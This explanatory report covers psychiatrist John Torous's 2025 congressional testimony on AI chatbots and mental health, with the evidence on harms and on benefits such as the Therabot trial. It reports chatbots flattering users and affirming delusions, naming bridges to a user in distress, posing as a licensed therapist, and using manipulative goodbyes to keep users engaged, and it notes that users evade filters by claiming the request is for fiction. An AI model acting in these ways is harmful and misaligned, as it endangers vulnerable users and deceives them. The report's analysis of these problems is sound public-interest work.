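# John Torous's 2025 testimony to Congress on AI chatbots and mental health

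## The hearing and its three witnesses

On 18 November 2025, the psychiatrist John Torous testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, at a hearing titled "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots". He told members that millions of Americans use chatbots for mental-health support that the makers never designed them to give, and that no sound, replicated research yet shows that a chatbot improves clinical outcomes. He asked Congress to fund that research and to clarify which federal rules apply. The other two witnesses were Marlynn Wei, also a psychiatrist, and Jennifer King, who studies privacy.

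Torous directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and is an associate professor at Harvard Medical School. He is board-certified in psychiatry and in clinical informatics, the medical specialty that deals with health data and computer systems, and has a background in electrical engineering and computer science. According to *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (Torous, 2025), he also led the work on the American Psychiatric Association's framework for evaluating technology. His research group reviewed the clinical evidence on mental-health chatbots in 2019 and 2025, and has surveyed AI mental-health legislation in all fifty states. It also runs simulations that give a chatbot the same invented case up to millions of times, because the answers vary. With the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patient advocacy organisation, the group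 is building public tests of how chatbots handle mental-health questions. Torous therefore knew the products first-hand, and he also had a stake in the outcome, since his field would gain from the research money and public benchmarks he asked for.

### Why an oversight subcommittee took up chatbots

The Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held the hearing. The full committee oversees the Department of Health and Human Services, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, according to House Democrats' *Committee on Energy and Commerce*. An oversight panel can ask how agencies apply existing law and whether the country needs new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* quotes a Supreme Court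 ruling that Congress's power to inquire is as broad as its power to legislate and spend, though constitutional rights limit it. A subcommittee can subpoena testimony and documents if it authorises the subpoena with a majority of its members present, under the House rule reproduced in Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations Table of Authorities* (2023).

A hearing does not change the law, however. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's list of subcommittee duties for the 116th Congress (2019–2021) assigned mental health, biomedical research, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main federal funder of medical research) to a separate health subcommittee. The oversight panel was responsible for supervising agencies and programmes. Much of what Torous requested would therefore depend on other people in Congress taking it up.

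One of those other panels, the health subcommittee, had already heard warnings about chatbots on 3 September 2025. Its session covered AI in health care broadly, and the witnesses included several company executives, but the dangers of chatbots for young people became a main topic. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for a comprehensive federal privacy law. Her top recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Psychology experts call for AI age controls and chatbot tailoring* (2025), were age-specific safeguards and chatbots tailored to each user. Members proposed no concrete framework for overseeing AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Lawmakers air concerns about risks of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Only John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician who would chair the November hearing, mentioned specific legislation, his bill on Medicare coverage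 of AI-enabled devices.

Later that month the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) used its "6(b)" authority, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

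On 16 September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", where parents described the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In written answers to senators afterwards (*Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*), Prinstein (2025) asked for ways to link consenting people's use of AI platforms to survey data or health records. Torous made a related request in November.

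Joyce and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the full committee, announced their own hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Joyce Announce Oversight and Investigations Hearing* (2025). They pointed to recent stories about chatbots' interactions with users and acknowledged that some providers had acted, but said that more oversight was needed. Four days before the hearing, the committee's Republican staff sent members a briefing memo, *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025). Its footnotes cite the FTC inquiry and news coverage of the bereaved parents, but not the 3 September health hearing. The only earlier committee activity it describes is a March session on online dangers to children. The September hearing therefore looks more like a precedent for the November one than a direct cause of it.

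The staff arranged the risks under three concerns:

- **Mental health.** The staff listed emotional dependence, manipulation, worsening loneliness and "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or breaks with reality that appear or worsen during chatbot use.
- **Child safety.** Children trust chatbots more readily than adults do, and several families had sued companies over deaths or suicide attempts.
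- **Privacy.** Many users treat the conversations as private, although companies owe them none of the confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer would.

The staff reviewed the companies' recent safety measures, including OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's decision to bar users under 18, but could not say whether these would protect people adequately. They also acknowledged that there was little data on how many minors use chatbots and for how long.

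No chatbot company or regulator testified. Each witness swore an oath and had five minutes for an opening statement. Nineteen members then questioned them in five-minute turns, with a break of more than an hour for votes on the House floor, according to Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*.

### Three kinds of chatbot, and the positions of Wei and King

The word "chatbot" covers quite different products, and Wei began by sorting them. Wei (2025), in *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*, distinguished three kinds:

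- **General-purpose chatbots**, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with many tasks. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text. Many people use them for advice and comfort, although emotional support was not their makers' main purpose.
- **Companion chatbots** play the part of a friend, romantic partner or fictional character, and their makers design them to create an emotional bond.
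- **Therapy chatbots** deliver mental-health support or psychotherapy. Earlier ones followed scripts, whereas newer ones compose their own replies. Few have gone through clinical testing.

The line between general-purpose and companion chatbots depends partly on the user. Wei noted that someone who spends long hours with a general-purpose chatbot and treats it as a person runs some of the same risks as a user of a companion chatbot. Torous's complaint that tools are being used for purposes nobody designed them for is mainly about general-purpose chatbots, while his complaint about missing clinical evidence is about products whose makers claim mental-health benefits.

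Wei said chatbots can give people cheap, immediate information about mental health, a place to think aloud without being judged, coping exercises and referrals to care. Wei was also readier than Torous to call early trials of therapy chatbots promising, but did not support replacing clinicians with them. Wei warned that the qualities that make chatbots appealing also make them dangerous, because a chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees can deepen dependence or reinforce a false belief. Wei proposed combining safeguards according to the "Swiss cheese model" from patient safety, which assumes that every safeguard has holes and relies on the next one to catch what slips through. These safeguards would include disclosure of known risks, independent clinical validation, human review of crises, stronger privacy protection and designs that do not simply maximise engagement. Wei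 admitted that some safeguards are untested. Little or no research shows that telling users they are talking to a machine reduces emotional dependence, and it is uncertain whether age verification works.

King, a privacy and data policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, spoke in a personal capacity and focused on what happens to the information people type into chatbots. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers records in a doctor's office but not conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*, King (2025) argued that companies have adopted social media's engagement-based business model, and that people reveal far more personal detail in a flattering, humanlike conversation than in a search box. The companies can then train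 new models on those conversations. King and colleagues had examined six US developers' privacy policies and found that all six used consumers' chats for training by default. At least two appeared to offer no way to opt out, half appeared to keep chats indefinitely, and only one said explicitly that it tried to remove identifying details before training. These practices create a privacy risk because a language model can memorise parts of its training data and later reproduce them word for word.

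King asked Congress for design standards, possibly including limits on the length and frequency of chats. King also asked for much less use of personal data in training and for public reporting of safety measurements. Torous, who also wanted more openness, said that companies want safer products but lack the incentives and guidelines to do costly work. King instead blamed the business model, since the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no professional duty to put a user's well-being ahead of revenue. If King is right, research and guidance alone will not be enough, because a safer design may be less profitable.

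### Torous's written and spoken statements

Torous submitted a written statement with sixteen references and then spoke for about five minutes. The two versions share many sentences, but what he presented to the subcommittee in writing as "four main points" became "four immediate actions" that Congress could take when he spoke.

| | Points in the written summary | Actions in the spoken statement |
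|---|---|---|
| First | Millions of people use AI tools for mental-health support that the makers did not design them to give, and companies have little incentive to invest in safety | Help companies share data securely with regulators and researchers |
| Second | No well-designed, peer-reviewed, replicated research shows that a chatbot making mental-health claims meaningfully improves clinical outcomes | Support rapid, neutral research at the NIH, and clearer standards of evidence |
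| Third | Misleading marketing and risky products harm consumers | Study the harms, including psychosis-like reactions and suicides after extended use |
| Fourth | AI can become a powerful tool for mental health if Congress guides the FDA, the FTC and the NIH | Stop companies from escaping FDA rules by claiming "wellness", use the FTC to protect privacy, and require explicit consent before companies train AI on mental-health data |

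The "actions" are less distinct in the transcript than in the table. Torous opened each one by describing a problem, and a listener had to pick out the request. Under the first heading, he cited OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide and the lawsuits against chatbot companies before he discussed data sharing.

The third and fourth points changed most. The written summary has no separate point about studying harm, but the document's body gives the subject its own section and makes the marketing problem the fourth point. Torous followed the body's order when he spoke. The summary's hopeful fourth point shrank to a few closing sentences about "rules of the road".

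The spoken statement also omits some of the support for his claims, including the two evidence reviews and the criticism of a trial whose comparison group received no treatment. It leaves out a request for clarity about which tools need premarket clearance (the FDA's permission to sell certain devices) and how companies should monitor products already on sale. Some of this material came up later during members' questions.

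Torous was also blunter in person than in his written testimony. He wrote that the FDA's efforts would have "little impact" if companies could sidestep regulation, but said at the hearing that they would have "no impact". After the sentence on missing clinical evidence, he added aloud, "None." In writing, he reported a concern that some companies may be training AI on patient data without explicit consent. At the hearing, he demanded real consent, "not a checkbox buried into terms and conditions".

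### Reception

The day after the hearing, the Republican majority of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a short selection of highlights, *Subcommittee on O&I Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots*. Besides the chairman, it quotes three members, all Republicans. Torous appears once, answering a question from Rick Allen of Georgia about teenagers growing dependent on chatbots. He compared a chatbot to a self-help book, which does good as long as it sticks to basic advice. He said a chatbot needs clear limits where it stops and hands the person over to a human. This was among his mildest remarks at the hearing. The selection omits King, as well as Torous's requests for NIH support and new FDA powers.

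Journalists focused on the warnings. Scripps News' *Lawmakers press tech and health experts on AI safety and data privacy* reported Torous's remark that guardrails, the measures meant to stop harmful replies, fade in very long conversations. It also reported his description of chatbot use as "a grand experiment" and his call for consent, but left out the claim that no chatbot has proven clinical benefits. The article presents "poorly trained dogs" as his comparison for chatbots in long conversations, but in the transcript he uses the phrase in a separate answer about simulations, to describe how chatbots ignore his researchers' corrections.

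In other coverage, LaCasse opened *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues* with psychosis and suicide, and saw ample room for bipartisan legislation. The summary of Fox News' podcast episode *Congress Scrutinizes AI Chatbots* (2025) highlighted "AI psychosis", privacy and poor responses to crises.

*Feasible but Fragile* (Clegg, 2025) quotes Torous from a December interview with the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). He was optimistic because Congress had not paid such early attention to social media, health apps or virtual reality. He said an oversight committee had "formed", though the subcommittee already existed and only the subject was new. Torous predicted the end of "AI exceptionalism in mental health", meaning that AI tools would face the same scrutiny as other clinical tools. He said that competition for clicks had ruined the market for mental-health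 apps, and that standards would let chatbot makers compete on safety and effectiveness instead. He wanted the first study to be large, open and transparent.

In the interview, Torous went further than he had before Congress in discussing what AI might eventually do. He suggested that detailed data on people's surroundings, bodies, emotions and words could support new definitions of mental illness and treatments that do not simply copy existing therapy. Clegg, a psychologist, wrote about him with open admiration and disclosed that Torous is editor in chief of *JMIR Mental Health*, a journal from the interview's publisher. The interview is a good guide to Torous's views but not an independent assessment of his testimony.

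## What Torous said about harm, vulnerable users and children

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Torous cited OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to show that people turn to general-purpose chatbots in a crisis. He said the company had reported that more than one million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The post he cited, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives only a percentage, about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The technology news site The Decoder multiplied that share by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, gave the hearing an outdated figure of more than 400 million weekly users, which would halve the total to 600,000. These totals are worldwide, although Torous presented his as evidence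 about Americans.

OpenAI warned that its estimate is rough. Such conversations are so rare that a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags innocent ones. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, it would flag 100 who have the condition and about 1,000 who do not. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the 1.2 million is. The figure could also undercount people in danger, since some never mention their plans to a chatbot.

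Even an exact count would measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Any product with hundreds of millions of users has some who are suicidal, and some may open a chatbot because they are already in crisis. To detect harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards and how similar people fared without the chatbot. National surveys aren't a fair comparison either, because they usually measure how many people considered or planned suicide in the past year, whereas OpenAI counted what users typed in one week.

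The quality of the replies bears more directly on harm. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had cut inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not publish the original rate. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about these subjects, the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked cases likely to provoke failures, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million users. The standard is also open to dispute, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

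Torous added that millions of Americans find some support in chatbots. Wei cited a study by Maples and colleagues in which 3% of students said an AI companion had helped stop their suicidal thoughts. This figure is also based on users' own reports, and it does not show what would have happened without the companion.

### Why safeguards fail

Joyce, the subcommittee's chairman, described a depressed teenager who asks a trusted chatbot for a quick and painless way to die. Torous answered that nobody can guarantee a perfectly safe reply, according to Rev's transcript, because chatbots are "probabilistic models" and not decision trees. A decision tree always follows the same path from the same question, but a language model builds its reply a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Safety training makes a harmful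 answer less likely but can't rule it out. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful, a million replies would include about 100 harmful ones.

Companies have added guardrails that look for particular words or phrases. Torous said these quickly disappear when a conversation continues for days, weeks or months, and that "even the chatbot itself seems to get confused". He based this on reports of people who came to harm, which do not measure how often guardrails hold in other long conversations.

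Other evidence supports Torous, though. Wei cited research by Laban and colleagues on "conversational drift", in which a model becomes less consistent as an exchange gets longer. OpenAI had also been working on the problem, and built a test from long conversations that it expected to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. Torous took his suicide figure from the post that reported this result, but did not mention the result. The result suggests that developers can reduce the weakness, although OpenAI ran the test itself and a single failure in such a conversation can be serious.

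Guardrails can fail in short conversations too. Wei described a test in which Moore and colleagues told a therapy chatbot that they had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot expressed sympathy and then named two. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to such mental-health prompts 93% of the time, general-purpose chatbots 60–80% of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots about half the time. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" would miss the question about bridges. Users can also get past some filters by claiming they need the information for a story.

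OpenAI had already started to change how it handles these conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before replying. OpenAI said these models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The company also planned to let users name trusted contacts.

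Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, asked which parts of a chatbot's design contribute to addictive use. Torous named four:

- social substitution, when a chatbot takes the place of meeting people;
- confirmation bias, when it keeps telling users that they are right;
- blurred reality, when it presents invented things as true;
- handing over one's judgement, when a person in a vulnerable state wants someone else to have the answer.

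He concluded that chatbots are in some ways "primed to prey on" psychological vulnerabilities. But only part of this list concerns design, because loneliness and the wish for someone else to decide exist before a person starts using a chatbot.

Developers control excessive agreement more directly than any other feature. Wei cited Cheng and colleagues, who found that models endorsed users' conduct 50% more than humans did, even in scenarios that most people would consider manipulative or deceptive. King pointed out that OpenAI had tried to make ChatGPT less flattering with GPT-5, and that many users objected. So companies can at least partly correct the fault, but doing so may annoy their customers.

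### Whether chatbots learned about mental health from Reddit

Torous also blamed the material that chatbots learn from. In his written statement, he said his team had reviewed the training sources of "many of these mental health AI tools" and found that the most common was the discussion site Reddit. At the hearing he made a broader claim, saying that the team had reviewed where "all of the chatbots" learn and that most had taken information from Reddit, which he called "slightly terrifying".

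The review he cited does not support the spoken version. *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 34 studies that had appeared by early December 2023. Torous was the corresponding author, and a journal published the review in 2025. The studies used 36 datasets, of which 20 (56%) came from social media such as Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese site Weibo. Reddit was the most common source. But most of the datasets were for detecting or classifying conditions, such as picking out posts by people with depression, not for teaching a chatbot to hold a conversation.

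The review also lists 26 mental-health systems that researchers had built on existing language models. For 20 of them, the researchers wrote instructions for the model but did not train it further. Most of the 26 used OpenAI's GPT models, whose training data Hua and colleagues mostly marked "Unknown". They noted that no developer had disclosed the full training data of any underlying model.

A later review of 29 articles, *Exploring the application boundaries of LLMs in mental health* (2026), similarly found that social media, including Reddit, was still the dominant source of data. This again describes the data that researchers use. Commercial models were probably also trained on a good deal of Reddit data, since King told members that developers built the first generation mainly from data scraped off the internet. Nobody outside the companies can say how much that data affects the way a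 chatbot responds in a mental-health conversation. This uncertainty supports Torous's wider argument that developers should disclose their sources.

### Psychotic-like reactions

Torous said it is known that some people develop psychotic-like reactions after extended chatbot use, but not why. His group was trying to model the risk but lacked the companies' data. He quoted a patient he had interviewed on a locked psychiatric ward, who said of a chatbot, "It told me I was doing really well". The patient thought the chatbot was trying to be supportive but clearly had not helped. Although this case illustrates a danger, it cannot establish what caused the breakdown.

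Wei was more cautious about "AI psychosis". The cases had come from the media, and it was uncertain whether chatbots cause delusions or contribute to them in people already at risk. In the reported cases, users believed that they had discovered a special truth, that the AI was godlike, or that it was their lover or closest friend. Wei cited a preprint by Dohnány and colleagues that proposes a feedback loop in which a user voices a false belief and the chatbot, which tends to agree with users and cannot check reality beyond online information, affirms it. The user then returns more convinced, and the chatbot affirms the stronger belief.

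OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychosis- or mania-related emergency, or about 560,000 people if there are 800 million users. The estimate has the same limits as the suicide figure and cannot show whether ChatGPT played any part. OpenAI's test of replies in more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, again chosen to be difficult, is more informative. The new GPT-5 model met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version, which people were using until shortly before the hearing. The previous version's poor results make the feedback loop more plausible but don't prove that it made anyone ill.

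### Addiction and parasocial relationships

Torous was more certain about addiction. He told Tonko there was "clear evidence" that some people become addicted to chatbots and neglect sleep, work, school or family. He stressed the word "some" and said that chatbots were not like smoking. He did not name a study or estimate how common the problem is.

The evidence is weaker than his wording implied. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, the same share as for suicidal planning. Its definition includes attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which overlaps with what Torous described but is not a diagnosis of addiction. Wei cited work linking intense companion use to lower wellbeing, especially among people with little human support. But people with smaller social networks are also more likely to seek out companions,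 so loneliness may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result. In a four-week study by Phang and colleagues, voice conversations with ChatGPT reduced loneliness at first, but the advantage shrank among heavier users.

Some companies do make it harder to leave a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found that five of six companion products gave emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to say goodbye, including guilt and pleas not to go. These tactics increased engagement as much as fourteenfold, and people kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This is good evidence that the design holds users' attention, but it does not show how many users become unable to stop.

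Torous claimed less about parasocial relationships, the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. He listed their effect on young people among the "less visible harms" and told Rick Allen that researchers are still learning about them. In a 2025 survey that Wei cited, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. One in three found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, and a third of teenage users had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person.

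Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and paediatrician, told the hearing that a third of people who use chatbots find them "more satisfying" than real conversation. That figure comes from a survey of teenagers, not all chatbot users, and includes those who found them only "as satisfying". About half of the teenagers surveyed distrusted the advice of AI companions. The survey shows that these relationships are common, but their long-term effect on social development remains unknown.

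Torous also counted people who lack digital skills as vulnerable, and his group runs a training programme for them. He called the exclusion of millions of Americans perhaps one of the most frightening harms, because they cannot even express their needs. This harm comes from being unable to use helpful technology, so restricting chatbots would not address it.

### The deaths and lawsuits

Torous mentioned "numerous" lawsuits over suicides but did not discuss individual cases. The best known concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious their son's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. The allegation differs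 from Torous's account of guardrails that fade, because the parents claim that OpenAI had not designed the product to act on the problem its systems detected.

Twelve days before the hearing, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions, even in people with no earlier mental-health problems (Fortune, 2025). In December, another suit became the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, after a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself. It was also the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

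The psychiatrist Joe Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people had died by suicide. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 over allegedly deceptive practices.

More families and users sued OpenAI in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 16 October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

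In late 2026, families suing OpenAI were in a San Francisco court, still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October. The company had struggled for revenue and faced suits over the deaths of minors. A bankruptcy filing usually pauses lawsuits against the company, so those cases may be delayed.

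The plaintiffs' chat records can show what a chatbot wrote and when, in far more detail than most evidence about a suicide, but not how often similar conversations end safely. A court could find a company negligent in one case without deciding whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

### Children and teenagers

Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, asked what age Congress should focus on for chatbots. The federal law on children's online privacy requires a parent's consent before companies collect data from children under 13, and the committee had worked on raising that age to 16. Torous said that 13 is certainly too young and that 16 is better, but that the right age could be closer to 17 or 18. He based this on brain development in general, not on studies comparing chatbot users of different ages. He also suggested neutral teaching materials about chatbots, which Congress could support without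 settling on an age.

Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked what regular chatbot use does to younger children's brains. Torous cited his team's meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies of prolonged screen time and internet use. He said it showed more fragmented attention, changes in social relationships, and a habit of remembering where to look facts up instead of the facts themselves. He saw no reason why heavy chatbot use would be different, but added that "we do not know specifically for chatbots". His inference is reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of how chatbots affect children, because screen-time research covers many activities, few of which involve a machine that answers a child personally. That difference could make chatbots worse than other screens, or more useful for learning.

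The hard part of Torous's self-help-book model is handing a user over to a person, because nobody expects a book to detect that its reader is in danger. In a study that Wei cited, Brewster and colleagues tested chatbots on adolescent health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to the mental-health cases 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. General-purpose chatbots made suitable mental-health referrals in 73% of cases, and companions did so in 11%.

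A referral may not be enough. Schrier doubted that a child who trusts a chatbot would leave it to call a stranger on 988, the US crisis line. Wei noted that some people want a human to step in during the riskiest conversations, so that help does not depend on the user clicking a button. Torous said some companies were starting to build such limits, but nobody had yet seen their effect.

### Age checks and reminders that the user is talking to a bot

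The witnesses differed over how to keep children away from unsafe chatbots. Torous supported age verification if companies could make it safe and ethical, but warned against using it as a "band-aid". He argued that restricting access to a dangerous product does not explain why it responds badly to children. King favoured California's approach, in which a parent enters the child's age on a phone or tablet and the device maker and app stores share the job of applying it. Wei added that the more reliable age-verification systems need biometric data such as face scans, which creates a new privacy problem for children.

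These positions are compatible, but the minimum age of 17 or 18 that Torous prefers only works if companies can tell how old users are, which requires the age checks he distrusts. Age checks can also help companies apply different rules to teenagers and adults. Wei approved of OpenAI's decision to stop users it identifies as teenagers from discussing suicide methods, even when they say it is for a play. But six of the ten people in Pierre's count of lawsuits were adults, whom no age limit would have protected. That supports Torous's view that the product itself has to improve.

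Torous and King disagreed more directly about disclosure notices. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked about chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Torous recalled one that gave out a real therapist's licence number, as a reporter discovered by calling the therapist. He wanted a permanent reminder that the user is talking to a bot, as a cheap and admittedly crude measure until something better exists. King, who has studied such disclosures, replied that people do not notice them, read them or take them seriously, and that companies should redesign the interaction instead.

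Wei had pointed out how little research there is on notices, but thought specific ones, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a licensed professional, would probably work better than general ones. Wei also doubted that a reminder would help someone who already believes the AI is a god. A notice may correct a user's mistake about who is replying, which is the problem Mullin raised, but a teenager who already knows that a companion is software and prefers it to friends would learn nothing from it.

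## What Torous counted as evidence that a chatbot works or is safe

Torous's strongest claim concerned benefits. In his written version, Torous said that "no well-designed, peer-reviewed, replicated research" proves a meaningful improvement in clinical outcomes from any chatbot "making mental health claims". This does not mean that chatbots help nobody, or that researchers have shown them to be useless. It means that nobody had yet produced evidence of a particular kind, and each condition excludes something:

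- "Well-designed" excludes trials without a comparison group and, for Torous, trials whose comparison group received nothing.
- "Peer-reviewed" excludes companies' own reports and papers that no journal has vetted.
- "Replicated" excludes any result that researchers have obtained only once, however good the trial.
- "Making mental health claims" limits the statement to products that someone presents as help for mental health, which leaves out most general-purpose chatbots.
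- "Meaningfully" excludes improvements that a statistical test can detect but a patient would hardly notice.
- "Clinical outcomes" excludes satisfaction, trust and time spent with the product. Torous cited a study he had co-written on people's experiences with generative chatbots as evidence that they can do some good. That is consistent with his claim, because users' accounts of being helped are not measurements of their symptoms.

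The replication condition is the most open to dispute. Read strictly, it requires researchers to test the same chatbot twice, and its maker might replace the underlying model before they finish. It could also be read more loosely, so that several good trials of similar chatbots would be enough. Torous left this open and asked the field to settle whether evidence for one tool can count for others in its category.

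He based the claim on two reviews by his own group. Vaidyam and colleagues published the first in July 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Torous called the clinical evidence at that time minimal. In 2025, Bodner and colleagues reviewed recent clinical studies of chatbots for anxiety and depression. They found that people were able and willing to use the chatbots, but that the studies had small, narrow samples and weak comparison groups, and gave too little evidence that the AI worked. Theirs is a narrative review, which discusses studies without combining the results in one calculation, so its conclusions depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. A larger review by Hua and colleagues, which Wei cited, supports the same conclusion. It covered 160 studies from 2020 to 2024, and only 16% of those on chatbots built on large language models had tested whether symptoms improved.

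Torous also quoted a patient who complained that a chatbot kept repeating itself and "did not seem that smart". One patient's complaint is much weaker evidence than Torous asked developers to provide.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known result on the other side comes from Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot built and tested at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot. The other 104 were a waitlist control group, who received nothing until the trial ended. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

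Wei and Torous both discussed the Therabot trial. Wei called its results promising, whereas Torous described it only as "one study" and used it to show how weak the evidence was. He cited a critical letter by Gratch and Essig in *NEJM AI*, and the letter's title quotes the title of the Therabot paper. Members of Congress could easily have missed that he and Wei meant the same trial, because he named neither the chatbot nor the researchers and did not cite the trial itself.

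Wei wrote that people with access to Therabot had a 51% reduction in depression and a 31% reduction in anxiety "compared to a wait-list group". That wording suggests that Therabot users improved by 51% more than the people who waited. In fact the percentages are average falls among Therabot users, as Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) makes clear. The people on the waitlist improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal by a researcher outside the trial, gives the average change on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27:

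| | Therabot group | Waitlist group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 points |
| After eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 points |

At eight weeks, the waitlist group had therefore improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, without using Therabot. A fall of 7.93 points that amounts to 51% implies a starting score of about 15.5. If the waitlist group started at the same level, its score fell by about 27%. The difference between the groups was then about 24 percentage points, which is sizeable but only about half the figure that Congress heard.

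Whether Therabot's effect is "meaningful" depends on how it is measured. Clinicians regard a five-point fall on the PHQ-9 as worthwhile for a patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups was less than five points. The five-point threshold is meant for change in one person, so a smaller average difference between groups can still mean that many more people in one group got noticeably better.

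For anxiety, The Mental Elf reports a difference of 0.79 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) at eight weeks, which researchers would usually call large. For worries about weight, the difference was 0.63, with a range of uncertainty from 0.07 (almost nothing) to 1.18 (very large).

Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compared the results with those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". No group in the trial received human therapy, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients. Around 27% of participants were already in treatment, and everyone knew whether they had the chatbot. The participants were volunteers who were probably more open to AI than the average patient, and most had a university degree.

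Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and contacted participants 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, which few people get from a commercial app. Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, said that no generative chatbot was ready to work in mental health on its own, a view Torous shares.

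The chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group, objected that the comparison group received no intervention and that Therabot's developer had run the study, in a letter that MindSite News published as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. Developers often run the first trial of a treatment because nobody else has a reason to, but their involvement is also why an independent team should repeat the trial.

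### Waitlists and digital controls

"In clinical research, everything beats a waitlist control," Torous wrote. A waitlist does help account for people who would have improved somewhat anyway, since many seek help when they feel worst. Scores fell by 4.22 points among those who waited, and without a comparison group, that much improvement would have looked like an effect of Therabot.

But comparison with a waitlist cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of receiving something. People who get a new app expect to feel better, spend time thinking about their problems and know that researchers are interested in them. They may also answer questionnaires about their mood the way they think the researchers want. People on the waitlist know they have missed out, and some may put off seeking other help because they expect the app soon. All of this can widen the gap between the groups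 even if the chatbot's therapeutic technique does nothing. The Therabot team tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with researchers, which reduces the problem but cannot remove the expectations.

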